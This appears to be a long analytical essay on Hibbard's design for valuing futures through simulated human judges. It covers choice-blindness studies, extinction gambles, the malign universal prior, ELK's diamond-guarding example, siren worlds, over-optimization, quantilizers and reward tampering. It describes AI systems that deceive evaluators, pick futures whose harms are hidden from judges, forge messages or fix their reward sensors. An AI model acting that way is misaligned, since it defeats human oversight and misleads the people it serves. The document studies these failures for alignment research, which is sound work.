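| wording | a request for a value between 0 and 1 | whether Ann rates her own life or the whole world |
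| time allowed | "a reasonable time limit" | a minute, a day or a month |
| information | sights and sounds that Ann explores | which places she can visit, and whether she learns causes and statistics |
| period | a short interval at the end of the future | how short, and whether she learns what led up to it |
| kind of judgment | an average of all answers in time | whether a first reaction counts as much as a considered view |

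Hibbard describes the question in more than one way, and the wording can change the answer. In equation 7.7, the model human rates her recent experience. For equation 7.9, he describes her answer sometimes as a value for her own history, h_d(z'), and sometimes as a value for the world of z'. If Ann were a wealthy woman in a predicted society with slaves, she might rate her experience 0.9 and the world 0.2.

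The length of the period being judged also matters. *Well-Being and Time* distinguishes how well a person is doing at a particular moment from how well a longer period, or her whole life, goes for her. Suppose the agent could rig an election, and the winners would then govern well. Judges who see only short scenes rate the year of the fraud 0.1 and every later year 0.9. An honest election would lead to slightly worse government, which they rate 0.85 every year. With one step per year and a discount factor γ of 0.99, rigging the election is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 89.2 and the honest election is worth 0.85/(1 − 0.99) = 85, so the agent rigs the election.

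If the judges also learn how each government came to power, and therefore rate every year after the fraud 0.3, rigging the election is worth only 29.8, so the agent doesn't rig it. Rigging would lead to the same future in both cases, and only the judges' view of that future has changed.

The time limit affects which of a person's judgments count. Suppose the agent shows model Ann a plan to move her town away from a river. In 60% of the continuations she answers at once and rates it 0.3, and in the other 40% she thinks for an hour and rates it 0.8. With a limit of one minute, equation 7.9 drops the slow answers and the valuation is 0.3. With a limit of two hours, it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5.

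*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes research suggesting that the brain values things in at least two ways. A habit-based system repeats whatever worked before, while a goal-directed system predicts results. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people might, on reflection, endorse only the goal-directed system's valuations. Equation 7.9 does not separate the two systems' valuations.

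### Why ratings instead of written rules?

Hibbard argues that rules are ambiguous and can conflict, and that assigning numerical values to outcomes resolves the conflicts. In his example, a robot police officer sees a gunman about to shoot someone. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, so the robot may have to break the First Law whatever it does.

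Hibbard instead assigns a number to each of nine outcomes. For instance, the outcome where the gunman is dead and the victim is unhurt gets 0.8, and the one where the victim is dead and the gunman is unhurt gets 0.2. With his probability estimates, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting 0.36, so the robot shoots. That decision depends on numbers somebody had to choose. The nine outcomes also describe only who was hit, so a person who thinks a machine should never kill could not express that view by valuing them.

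Asking model humans for the numbers means the designers don't have to write such a table. Hibbard compares the task to statistical translation to argue that a machine could learn to predict the answers, but a translation program learns from sentences that people have already translated, and a bilingual reader can check its work. People do not normally explore whole futures and rate them, so the history h_m will contain few examples of the answers the agent needs unless the surrogates ask people to practice on imaginary futures.

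Hibbard cites Muehlhauser and Helm for the claim that people cannot write down their values. Muehlhauser and Helm distrust written principles, warning that a powerful machine that tried to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. They also think it is unsafe for a machine to learn ethical principles from examples, because it may pick up a coincidental pattern and because it will create situations unlike any of the examples.

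### The experiment with the photographs

Hibbard cites an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*). Each of 120 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in 15 pairs of photographs, and the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs in three of the pairs.

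The researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of these (13%) at the time. Later interviews gave them several chances to mention a suspicion, but even counting those, they detected no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed slightly more swaps, but using less similar faces made no significant difference.

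Independent raters compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped photographs, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. After a swap, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might explain his choice by saying he liked dark hair. Of the people who noticed no swap at all, 84% said they would have noticed one.

Later accounts changed some details. Hibbard describes the participants as men, as do Muehlhauser and Helm, but 70 of the 120 were women. Muehlhauser and Helm also give "I like her smile" as a reason invented by people who had originally chosen a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues instead describe a participant who had chosen a smiling woman and, while holding the solemn woman's photograph, said that the woman had smiled.

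The experiment supports Hibbard's claim about rules. To write down her values, a person has to know why she prefers one thing to another, but these participants gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. However, the choices were about strangers' faces and had no consequences. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them.

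### Do people know their own ratings?

The same trick works on ratings. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, and the experimenter asked people to explain their answers.

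People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. On the scale from 1 to 9, the ratings in the undetected cases averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction of the reversal. On Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1, this is like changing 0.775 to 0.225 without the person noticing. People were more likely to notice the change when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of extreme ratings, 1 or 9.

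*Self-delivered misinformation* reports a similar result for answers that participants marked on a 96 mm line. The experimenters moved 161 marks by an average of 55.7 mm. Participants corrected 61% of the moved marks, but 72% of participants missed at least one.

These results are weaker evidence against using ratings than against using rules. The experiments tested whether people notice a change to an earlier answer, not whether they would give the same answer if asked again. People did badly at explaining their ratings and defending earlier ones, but Hibbard's agent never asks a model human to do either.

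But if Ann can defend 0.775 and 0.225 equally well, she may have no settled view for the agent to discover. Running the model 10,000 times would give a precise average of her answers to one question in one setting, but it would not show whether a different wording would have changed all of them.

The designers also can't safely keep her ratings consistent by reminding her of earlier ones. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in earlier studies, people's liking for a rejected option increased soon after an experimenter presented it as their choice.

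### Is a rating the same as a value?

Even a stable preference may poorly describe what someone values. Economists infer preferences from people's choices and can ignore the reasons for them. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that preference is therefore insufficient to define value.

One of Sotala's objections is that it has difficulty with inner conflict. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one test, a small child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala adds that wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, so a person can crave something without enjoying it.

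Ratings avoid part of this problem. A child asked to rate the results would presumably rate five treats above two, whichever tray she pointed at. But an addict's rating of a future full of drugs still depends on whether the agent asks how much he wants it, how much he would enjoy it, or whether he would want to be the person living in it.

Sotala also objects that preferences alone do not show how to extend a value to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land with no upper limit. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew that people favored unlimited ownership, but not what they wanted it for, could not have predicted that they would give it up.

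Hibbard's agent could ask its model of a landowner to rate a world with air travel. The model would have to generalize the landowner's values to that world. Whether its answer matched the real landowner's would depend on whether it had captured his reasons, which the agent never observes.

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards before, and that positive or negative feelings attach to these concepts. He calls this definition preliminary. To apply it to Hibbard's design, someone would have to find the concepts inside the model human, which asking questions was meant to avoid.

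### Forcing values into a utility function

Hibbard admitted in 2012 that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent someone's preferences among gambles if and only if those preferences meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if Ann ranks outcome L between a worse outcome K and a better outcome M, some gamble between K and M is exactly as good to her as L. Independence requires that if she prefers M to L, she still prefers it after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

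The agent can work with people who violate these conditions because it only needs a number for each history. Hibbard points out that the designers can assign any numbers, and that an agent that maximizes the expected value of those numbers will always meet all four conditions.

But the agent's consistent preferences can misrepresent the person's. Suppose Ann would choose the city over a farm, a farm over the coast, and the coast over the city. Her ratings might be 0.7 for the city, 0.6 for the farm and 0.5 for the coast. The agent then prefers the city to the coast, although Ann would choose the coast. Any three numbers would contradict at least one of her choices.

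### What would Ann want if she knew more?

Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want under better conditions. On Peter Railton's account, it is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) explains that such accounts are attractive partly because they make a person's good depend on something in herself.

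Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this family of theories, in which they include David Lewis's, as a promising basis for a machine's goals. They describe a woman who wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that worked out what she would want after reflection might resolve such conflicts, and would leave room for moral progress. They concede that nobody knows which method to use or how far different people's values would converge.

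Hibbard's judge knows much less than an ideal adviser. She judges a future from outside, and Hibbard listed this as a problem with his estimate of human values. For example, pictures of a village may show her its poverty more clearly than its people's contentment.

Giving the judge full information would raise a different problem. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view from which a person knows what living each of her possible lives would be like. She and David Sobel both criticized this ideal. Sobel, as quoted by Murphy (1999), worries that the limits the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things. For example, a villager may love her quiet life partly because she has known no other. An adviser who remembers many livelier lives cannot experience the village as she does,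 but an adviser who has forgotten those lives has nothing to compare it with.

Equation 7.9 avoids this difficulty because every rating starts again from Ann as she is now, and she sees only one future. However, this means she never compares two futures. She might rate each of them 0.8 when she sees it alone, yet strongly prefer one if she saw both. If the designers let her see many futures before rating any, her ratings might become more consistent, but the experience would change her and Sobel's objection would apply again.

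Rosati also argues, in the summary by Norlin (1995), that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Present Ann's ratings clearly meet this condition. More facts and more time to reflect make her a better-informed judge, but may also make her less like the woman whose values the agent is supposed to serve.

### Would the agent avoid human extinction?

Hibbard argued that the agent is guaranteed not to cause human extinction through an unintended instrumental action. He reasoned that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, that the agent's utility function will therefore do the same, and that the agent acts to increase its utility. He extended the argument to any unintended instrumental action that a large majority of people abhor.

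The argument works against the danger Hibbard had in mind, which he illustrates with Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi. That AI might destroy humanity to obtain more computers, because its utility doesn't depend on whether people survive. Because the utility of Hibbard's agent does depend on this, the agent will choose a future that people rate well above 0 over certain, immediate extinction.

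But the agent maximizes expected utility, so a very low rating for extinction does not rule out risking it. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of a future that everyone rates 0.9 and a 30% chance of extinction, which everyone rates 0. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the alternative is a safe plan that leads to a future everyone rates 0.6, the agent chooses the risky plan.

If people rate the better future g and the safe one s, the agent gambles on the better future whenever the chance of extinction is below 1 − s/g. Equation 7.15 makes the agent more cautious by giving extra weight to low ratings, but the agent still gambles when the chance of extinction is low enough.

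| How the agent combines the ratings | It gambles if the risk of extinction is below |
|---|---|
| mean | 33.3% |
| mean of f(x) = log2(1 + x) | 26.8% |
| mean of f(x) = log10(1 + 9x) | 15.9% |

The agent might choose certain extinction if it came late enough. Suppose one plan keeps people safe and their ratings at 0.6, while another raises the ratings to 0.9 at every step until it kills everyone. With γ at 0.99, the agent prefers the second plan if extinction is at least 110 steps away. The judges cannot prevent this by rating the good years lower, because each state sequence z' ends with the scene they are rating and leaves out the later extinction. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences count. Raising it to 0.999 moves the threshold to about 1,100 steps.

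It would help to add the assumption that the ratings reflect people's attitudes to risk. The agent could ask Ann what chance of extinction she would accept in exchange for the better future. If her limit is one in a million, she must rate the safe future at least 0.999999 times as high as the better one, for example at 0.8999991 if she rates the better one at 0.9. Hardly anyone would give such ratings without thinking about gambles. If Ann prefers the better future but would accept no risk of extinction, however small, to get it, she violates the continuity condition, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

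Even then, the agent would avoid only the risks that people, on the whole, would refuse, and the judges would also have to know what follows each scene. Hibbard's stronger conclusion would follow if no risky plan ever offered a large enough improvement over the safe ones, but he gives no reason to expect this when the agent can invent new technologies.

The designers could instead forbid any plan whose predicted risk of extinction exceeds a fixed limit. The limit could not be zero, because a probabilistic model may give almost every plan some chance of extinction. The limit would also be outside the utility function, so the agent would have a reason to remove it.

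## What happens when the agent's model or the human judge is wrong?

A future's rating can be too high for two reasons. The environment model q_m may predict that Ann would rate the future 0.9 when the real Ann would rate it 0.2. Or the model may predict her rating correctly, but Ann may have missed something terrible in the future she explored. The acting agent searches for the plan with the highest expected rating, which favors plans whose ratings are too high.

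### A program that fits everything so far

Hibbard asks when the highest-scoring program, λ(h), is the program q that generated the history h. For any rival program q', the probability that q' outscores q on a history generated by q is at most φ(q')/φ(q), however long the history is. A rival ten bits longer than q therefore outscores it with probability at most 1/1,024. If the rival is shorter than q, the ratio is above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the probability.

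Hibbard proves that the chance of selecting the shorter rival q' still falls to zero as the history grows, provided that some feature of the history, such as how often a particular exchange occurs, settles at a different average under q' than under q. His averages weight all possible sequences of actions equally, as though the surrogates asked their questions at random. Real surrogates would ask about work, family and the news, and might never ask how people would feel about a kind of society that has never existed.

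Suppose the true program is 20 bits longer than a rival because it includes a rule about how people react to a society without work, and the two programs agree about every answer in the history. The rival's score is then 2^20 (about a million) times as high, and another century of similar conversations would not change this ratio. Testing both programs on held-out conversations wouldn't distinguish them either, so the estimated error could be close to zero.

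A few relevant answers would correct the mistake. If the true program gives an actual answer a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.1, that answer improves the true program's relative score by a factor of 9, so seven such answers outweigh the 20 bits. But somebody has to know which question to ask, and people who have always worked may answer it differently from people who have just explored a detailed picture of the society.

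### Programs that predict well and then mislead

The rival program in this example is wrong by accident. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a preference for short programs can also favor programs containing intelligent beings who give false predictions on purpose. His argument concerns the universal prior, which AIXI uses to weight programs by length. It is also called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it.

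Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. The prior depends on a program's length but not its running time, so a program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can have a high weight if the laws of that universe are short. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He guesses that 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a cell from which to read the program's output.

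The beings in this universe might realize that someone elsewhere could be making decisions with the universal prior, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it. They could simulate that person's world and put correct predictions where their program's output is read, so that the program keeps its weight as evidence comes in. When an important decision came up, they could switch to a false prediction that serves their own aims.

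The alternative to this program is one that simulates our universe directly. That program has to specify the laws of physics and also which sensor, on which planet, produces the data. The beings can find such sensors for themselves by looking for places where someone is using the prior to decide something important. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by ignoring universes where the prior gives them little weight, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these factors would correspond to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

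One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu answers that the beings themselves choose to switch, so the program contains no instruction to do so and their deception adds nothing to the program's length.

A more serious objection is that beings inside a simulated universe couldn't tell which of its events become the program's output, so they would have to guess. If they guessed wrong, they would have no influence, and if they interfered with the output too early, their program would lose its weight.

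The forum post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. The universal prior is incomputable, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but practical substitutes favor programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. So although the beings could influence the universal prior, they could only predict the use of priors they could not influence. A commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, since an expert who advises a government can guess how it will weigh her advice without simulating the government.

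Cole Wyeth had been skeptical of Christiano's argument but partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior does not assume that its user is a computer inside the world it predicts, so bits are needed to specify that the data come from a robot rather than from the inside of a star. The beings, by contrast, would be interested only in decision makers. Wyeth finds it unclear whether the laws of the beings' universe take more bits to specify than the location of our sensor, which is roughly the question that remains.

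He also says the argument requires the beings' universe to be simple and to produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

Hibbard's finite programs still have no penalty for running time, and a short program can reserve an enormous amount of memory, so simulated universes remain possible. Because λ(h) is computable, the objection that nobody could simulate its use is weaker. But a universe with fixed memory can't completely simulate a search that runs that universe as a candidate, so the beings in it would still have to guess part of the result.

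Hibbard's agent keeps only the highest-scoring program, so a misleading program determines all of the agent's predictions if it scores higher than the honest one, and has no influence if it scores lower.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry to AI systems trained to make predictions. A predictor may be uncertain how its data reach it and assign some probability to the data coming from a simulation. A future malign AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor and altering events in them. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a simulation. If someone asks it to assume that a one-in-a-billion event has happened, a simulation may be the more likely explanation, and the predictor's answer may depend on what the simulators would do next.

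The chance of catching a misleading program depends on whether its predictions are ever checked. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a person who thinks in a sealed room for a year while others use a predictor to learn her conclusion in advance. Her real answer at the end of the year can expose a false prediction, though people may already have acted on it. Most valuations in Hibbard's design are never checked this way, because the real Ann never explores the futures that the agent rejects.

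### Futures that look better than they are

Even if the model is perfect and predicts exactly how Ann would rate each future after exploring it, her rating still depends on what she notices.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a building full of machinery that is too complicated for its owner to operate. For each possible sequence of actions, a learned model predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video they would like. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. People rate all of these actions equally because the predicted videos look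 the same.

In equation 7.9, Ann judges the future from pictures and sound, so she can still be fooled by a forged test result, which model-based utility functions were supposed to prevent. She may believe a result that reads "healthy" even though the patient is sick in the model's state sequence z', because the pictures and sound leave out the information that would change her mind.

More cameras would help in simple cases, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might deceive every camera, and it seems dangerous to keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from its own security system. They would prefer to ask the model directly whether the diamond is still there, so they consider training a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal state.

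People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts the model's information about the diamond into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the human simulator is wrong. If people make mistakes when labeling the training cases, training favors the human simulator, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes.

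Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one attempt to favor the direct translator. When a real diamond and a fake look identical on camera, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator's answer depends on which one is there. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. However, a reporter could also get this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers, which would make its answers vary without making them true.

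Equation 7.9 uses a human simulator by design, because a valuation is whatever Ann would say after looking at the scene. This lets Hibbard avoid interpreting the model's internal states. To let Ann ask whether the test result was genuine, the designers would need a direct translator, which would bring back the matching problem from the John Smith example.

### Can the judge find the problem herself?

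Hibbard's judge can choose what to look at, which gives her an advantage over someone watching a fixed camera. For example, she can leave the hospital's records office and visit the patient. How much this helps depends on how common the problem is and where it is.

Suppose a future contains 1,000 places, and each judge visits 20 of them at random. Judges who see something terrible rate the future 0.1, and the others rate it 0.9. If 50 of the places are terrible, about 64% of the judges find at least one, and the mean rating falls to 0.39. If only one place is terrible, such as a secret prison, about 2% find it and the mean is 0.88, so the prison would have almost no effect on the utility.

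The agent can also predict where people tend to look, because its model of Ann includes the places she will visit. If two futures are equally bad, but in one the bad places are where judges rarely go, that future gets the higher rating, so the agent prefers it even if it has no intention to hide anything.

Hidden problems can also affect how the agent uses resources. Suppose a town's value is the average of two scores, one for the condition of its streets and one for the condition of its water pipes. Judges can see the streets but assume the pipes are in average condition, with a score of 0.6.

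| Plan | Streets | Pipes | Judges' rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repair both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| spend everything on the streets | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The agent neglects the pipes. To prevent this, the judges would have to know how much their view leaves out and lower their ratings accordingly.

Alignment researchers use the term *siren world* for a future that seems irresistibly attractive but conceals terrible features. In the original thought experiment, an evil AI must propose futures for people to inspect, and it designs one that passes all their checks. If such a future is possible, an unrestricted search for the best-rated future can find it even without an evil AI to design it.

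A future designed entirely to impress the judges can get the highest rating, even if good futures outnumber siren worlds. Good futures might be more numerous, since it is usually easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it. But a society arranged for an imaginary visitor might constantly advertise its happiness at every street corner, which a really good society has no reason to do, and so could get a higher rating even if it hid nothing.

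### What does searching do to the errors?

Errors do more damage when the agent selects the future with the highest rating. Suppose 10,000 futures are each worth 0.5, and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical rating is close to 0.5, but the largest of 10,000 such errors is usually about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, so the top future is rated about 0.88. If one future were worth 0.8 and its rating had the same kind of error, the agent would choose it only about a fifth of the time.

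Taking the mean rating of many people removes independent errors. If each person's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and N people also share an error with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the error in their mean is

s² + σ²/N

With σ = 0.1, no shared error and a million people, the highest-rated of the 10,000 futures scores only about 0.5004. A shared error of s = 0.05 raises that score to about 0.69, and adding more people makes almost no difference.

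In Hibbard's design, the model humans are likely to share the errors that matter most. They all belong to one program, so a mistake in that program can affect all of them. They also explore the same future, so anything hidden from one is likely to be hidden from the others.

If futures differ in value and the rating errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated future is still the best choice on the available evidence, although it will usually be worth less than its rating. Rare, very large errors make selection dangerous. Suppose the true values of most futures have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and their ratings have independent errors with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that one future in 10,000 is a trap, worth 0 but rated 0.95.

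| Futures compared | Top rating without a trap | True value without a trap | Chance of a trap | Average true value of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 9.5% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 63% | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.84 | 0.67 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Comparing more futures improves the agent's choice at first. Beyond a few hundred, the growing chance of choosing a trap outweighs the improvement, even though the rating of the chosen future keeps rising. This is called over-optimization. The agent can't detect the problem from its utility function, because the trap has the highest utility. More computing power makes the problem worse unless it also makes the ratings more accurate.

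### Pessimism and requests for help

The agent can guard against errors in its model by keeping several programs instead of one. It asks the model humans in each program to rate a plan and uses the lowest rating.

| Plan | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| society without work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| shorter working week | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

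An agent using only program 1, or the mean of all three, chooses the society without work. The pessimistic agent chooses the shorter week.

If the true program is among those the agent keeps, the lowest rating of a plan can't be higher than the true one, so the real valuation of the chosen plan is at least as high as the agent's estimate, however many plans it compares. The agent doesn't need to know which program is true. To make it likely that it keeps the true program, the agent could add programs in order of their scores until they have, say, 99% of the total weight. Hibbard's search already has to examine a vast number of programs, but the agent would now have to evaluate every plan with every program it kept.

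Pessimism also makes the agent too cautious. Adding a program can never raise the estimates, only lower them, and with enough programs, nearly every new idea will get a terrible rating from at least one of them. As long as the true program was also present, a misleading program of the kind Christiano describes could no longer make a bad plan look good. But it could still push the agent toward a mediocre plan by giving better plans low ratings.

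The agent can recover some of the lost opportunities by asking real people for help. It might ask when its best plan's lowest rating falls below some limit, or when the programs disagree too much about a promising plan. In the table, a real answer about the society without work would show whether program 3 was right. If the programs made definite predictions and one program was true, every question on which they disagreed would eliminate at least one program, so an agent with 1,000 programs would need at most 999 such questions. With probabilistic programs, it would need more, because one surprising answer does not prove a program wrong.

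Asking for help takes people's time, and in an emergency the agent may have to wait for an answer before it can act. A more basic limit is that pessimism about the model does not protect against siren worlds, which are futures that fool everyone who judges them. All accurate programs will predict that people rate such a future highly, so even the lowest predicted rating is high and the agent has no reason to ask for help. If it asked anyway, the real people would make the same mistake.

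### Limiting the search

Another approach is to limit the agent's search to a small set of plans that people have chosen for other reasons. For example, 25 yes-or-no questions about policy give 2^25 combinations, or about 34 million. That may be few enough to contain no siren world, provided that siren worlds are much rarer than one in 34 million and nobody has designed the options to impress the judges.

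A *quantilizer* puts a number on this kind of caution. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a competent person would propose it. It then picks a plan at random from the highest-rated fraction α of that distribution. Since it is choosing from a group that has a total probability of α, no plan can become more than 1/α times as likely as before:

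P(quantilizer picks a plan) ≤ P(base distribution picks it) / α

The same factor limits the expected harm. If one in a million plans in the base distribution would be disastrous, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous plan in each decision. The bound holds even if every disastrous plan is a siren world with a perfect rating, so it covers errors by the judge as well as errors in the model.

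In the example with one trap in 10,000 futures, choosing at random from the top 1% gives an average true value of 0.59, slightly better than the best row of the table. The top 0.01% contains only traps, so the average there is 0. The designers must therefore choose α well above the proportion of traps, but they can't measure that proportion if the traps fool everyone who inspects them.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If each decision has a 1% chance of a trap, the chance of at least one trap in 100 decisions is 63%. If the agent applies the rule separately to each step of a plan, the factors multiply. With α = 0.01, the rule can make a two-step sequence up to 100² = 10,000 times more likely and a ten-step sequence up to 10^20 times more likely, which is no protection. The rule works better when the agent applies it once to a complete plan.

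The main drawback is that the quantilizer's plans, as well as its safety, depend on the base distribution. If people would almost never propose a certain cure for a disease, the quantilizer will almost never choose it, however high its rating. Some plans that people do propose are also dangerous. If one proposal in 1,000 is to build an agent that searches without any limit, and all such proposals are rated in the top 1%, then a quantilizer choosing from that top 1% will pick one of them 10% of the time.

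## How do other formal designs obtain human valuations?

Pessimism and quantilization change how an agent uses valuations, but the valuations still come from model humans who look at a predicted future. Other researchers' designs rely instead on evidence about what people want, on what somebody would say in an imagined situation, or on real people who check the agent's work.

### Dewey's value learner

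When Daniel Dewey criticized reward in 2011, he also proposed an alternative, the value learner. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from the evidence, how likely each one is to be correct. It gives a history h the utility

Σ_u P(u | h) u(h)

where the sum runs over the pool and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the correct function, given everything in h.

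The agent values each possible future using the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. *Value learners & wireheading* introduces the idea with a drone that brings someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely to be right, and the drone can phone first to ask which one is. If it flies without phoning, it expects a utility of 0.5. If it phones, it will know where to go and expects a utility of 1, so it has a reason to ask.

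Hibbard remarked that Dewey's sum is itself one fixed utility function, since it takes a history and returns a number. The agent therefore has no reason to remove its learning rule, which is part of the function it already maximizes. But the design depends on P(u | h), which Dewey left unspecified.

Suppose a gardening agent assigns probability 0.8 to its owner wanting vegetables and 0.2 to its owner wanting gravel. Vegetables grow successfully half the time, so planting them is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Laying gravel always works and is worth 0.2. The agent could also forge a message in which the owner asks for gravel. If the agent computes P(u | h) as though every message were genuine, gravel is worth 1 after the forgery, so the agent forges the message. If it accounts for the forgery, which is also part of h, gravel is still worth 0.2 and the agent plants vegetables.

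Forged answers are easier to handle than real answers that the agent has influenced. The agent might persuade its owner to want gravel, or ask her only on days when she is tired of weeding. A designer who could write a P(u | h) that weighted all such evidence correctly would already have solved most of the problem.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier proposals of this kind, including Dewey's, as speculative or vague. They specify reward as the agent's evidence about the true utility function u*. A person whose utility function is u* sees the state s of the world and sends the reward u*(s). The agent doesn't know u*, and if it has tampered with the signal, the reward r it receives may differ from u*(s). They analyze a single action a followed by a single reward.

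The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts events: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of then observing reward r, tampering included. C is about values. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all the utility functions that give s the value r. When the agent observes r in state s, it rules out every function that gives s a different value. The value of an action is

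V(a) = Σ_s,r,u B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

This alone does not change the agent's behavior. Every utility function consistent with the reward r gives the state exactly the value r, so expected utility equals expected reward and the agent tampers as before. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that considers two utility functions and can either keep a game undecided or lose it.

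| Utility function | Undecided | Lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 (the true one) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u_2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The program's best plan is to lose the game and fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost game rules out u_1, so the program becomes certain that losing was the goal and values the result at 1, compared with 0 for keeping the game undecided.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is a consistency condition. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s the action could lead to and every reward r,

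B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent must expect each reward with exactly the probability that its beliefs about values imply. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this condition, because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3. To apply the condition, the designers only need to be able to read the agent's probabilities, without listing the ways of tampering or finding the sensor inside the agent's model.

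The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). If B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel when multiplied, and summing over r gives

Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

So the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about values in any particular direction, which is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does. The value of a permitted action becomes

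V(a) = Σ_s,u B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The formula no longer includes reward, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. In the chess example, losing is now worth (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, and the program keeps the game undecided.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, in which an agent could leave its reward alone, invert it, or fix it at −3 or 3. A standard reward agent always fixed it at 3. Under most settings, the condition limited the constrained agent to states where the reward was intact.

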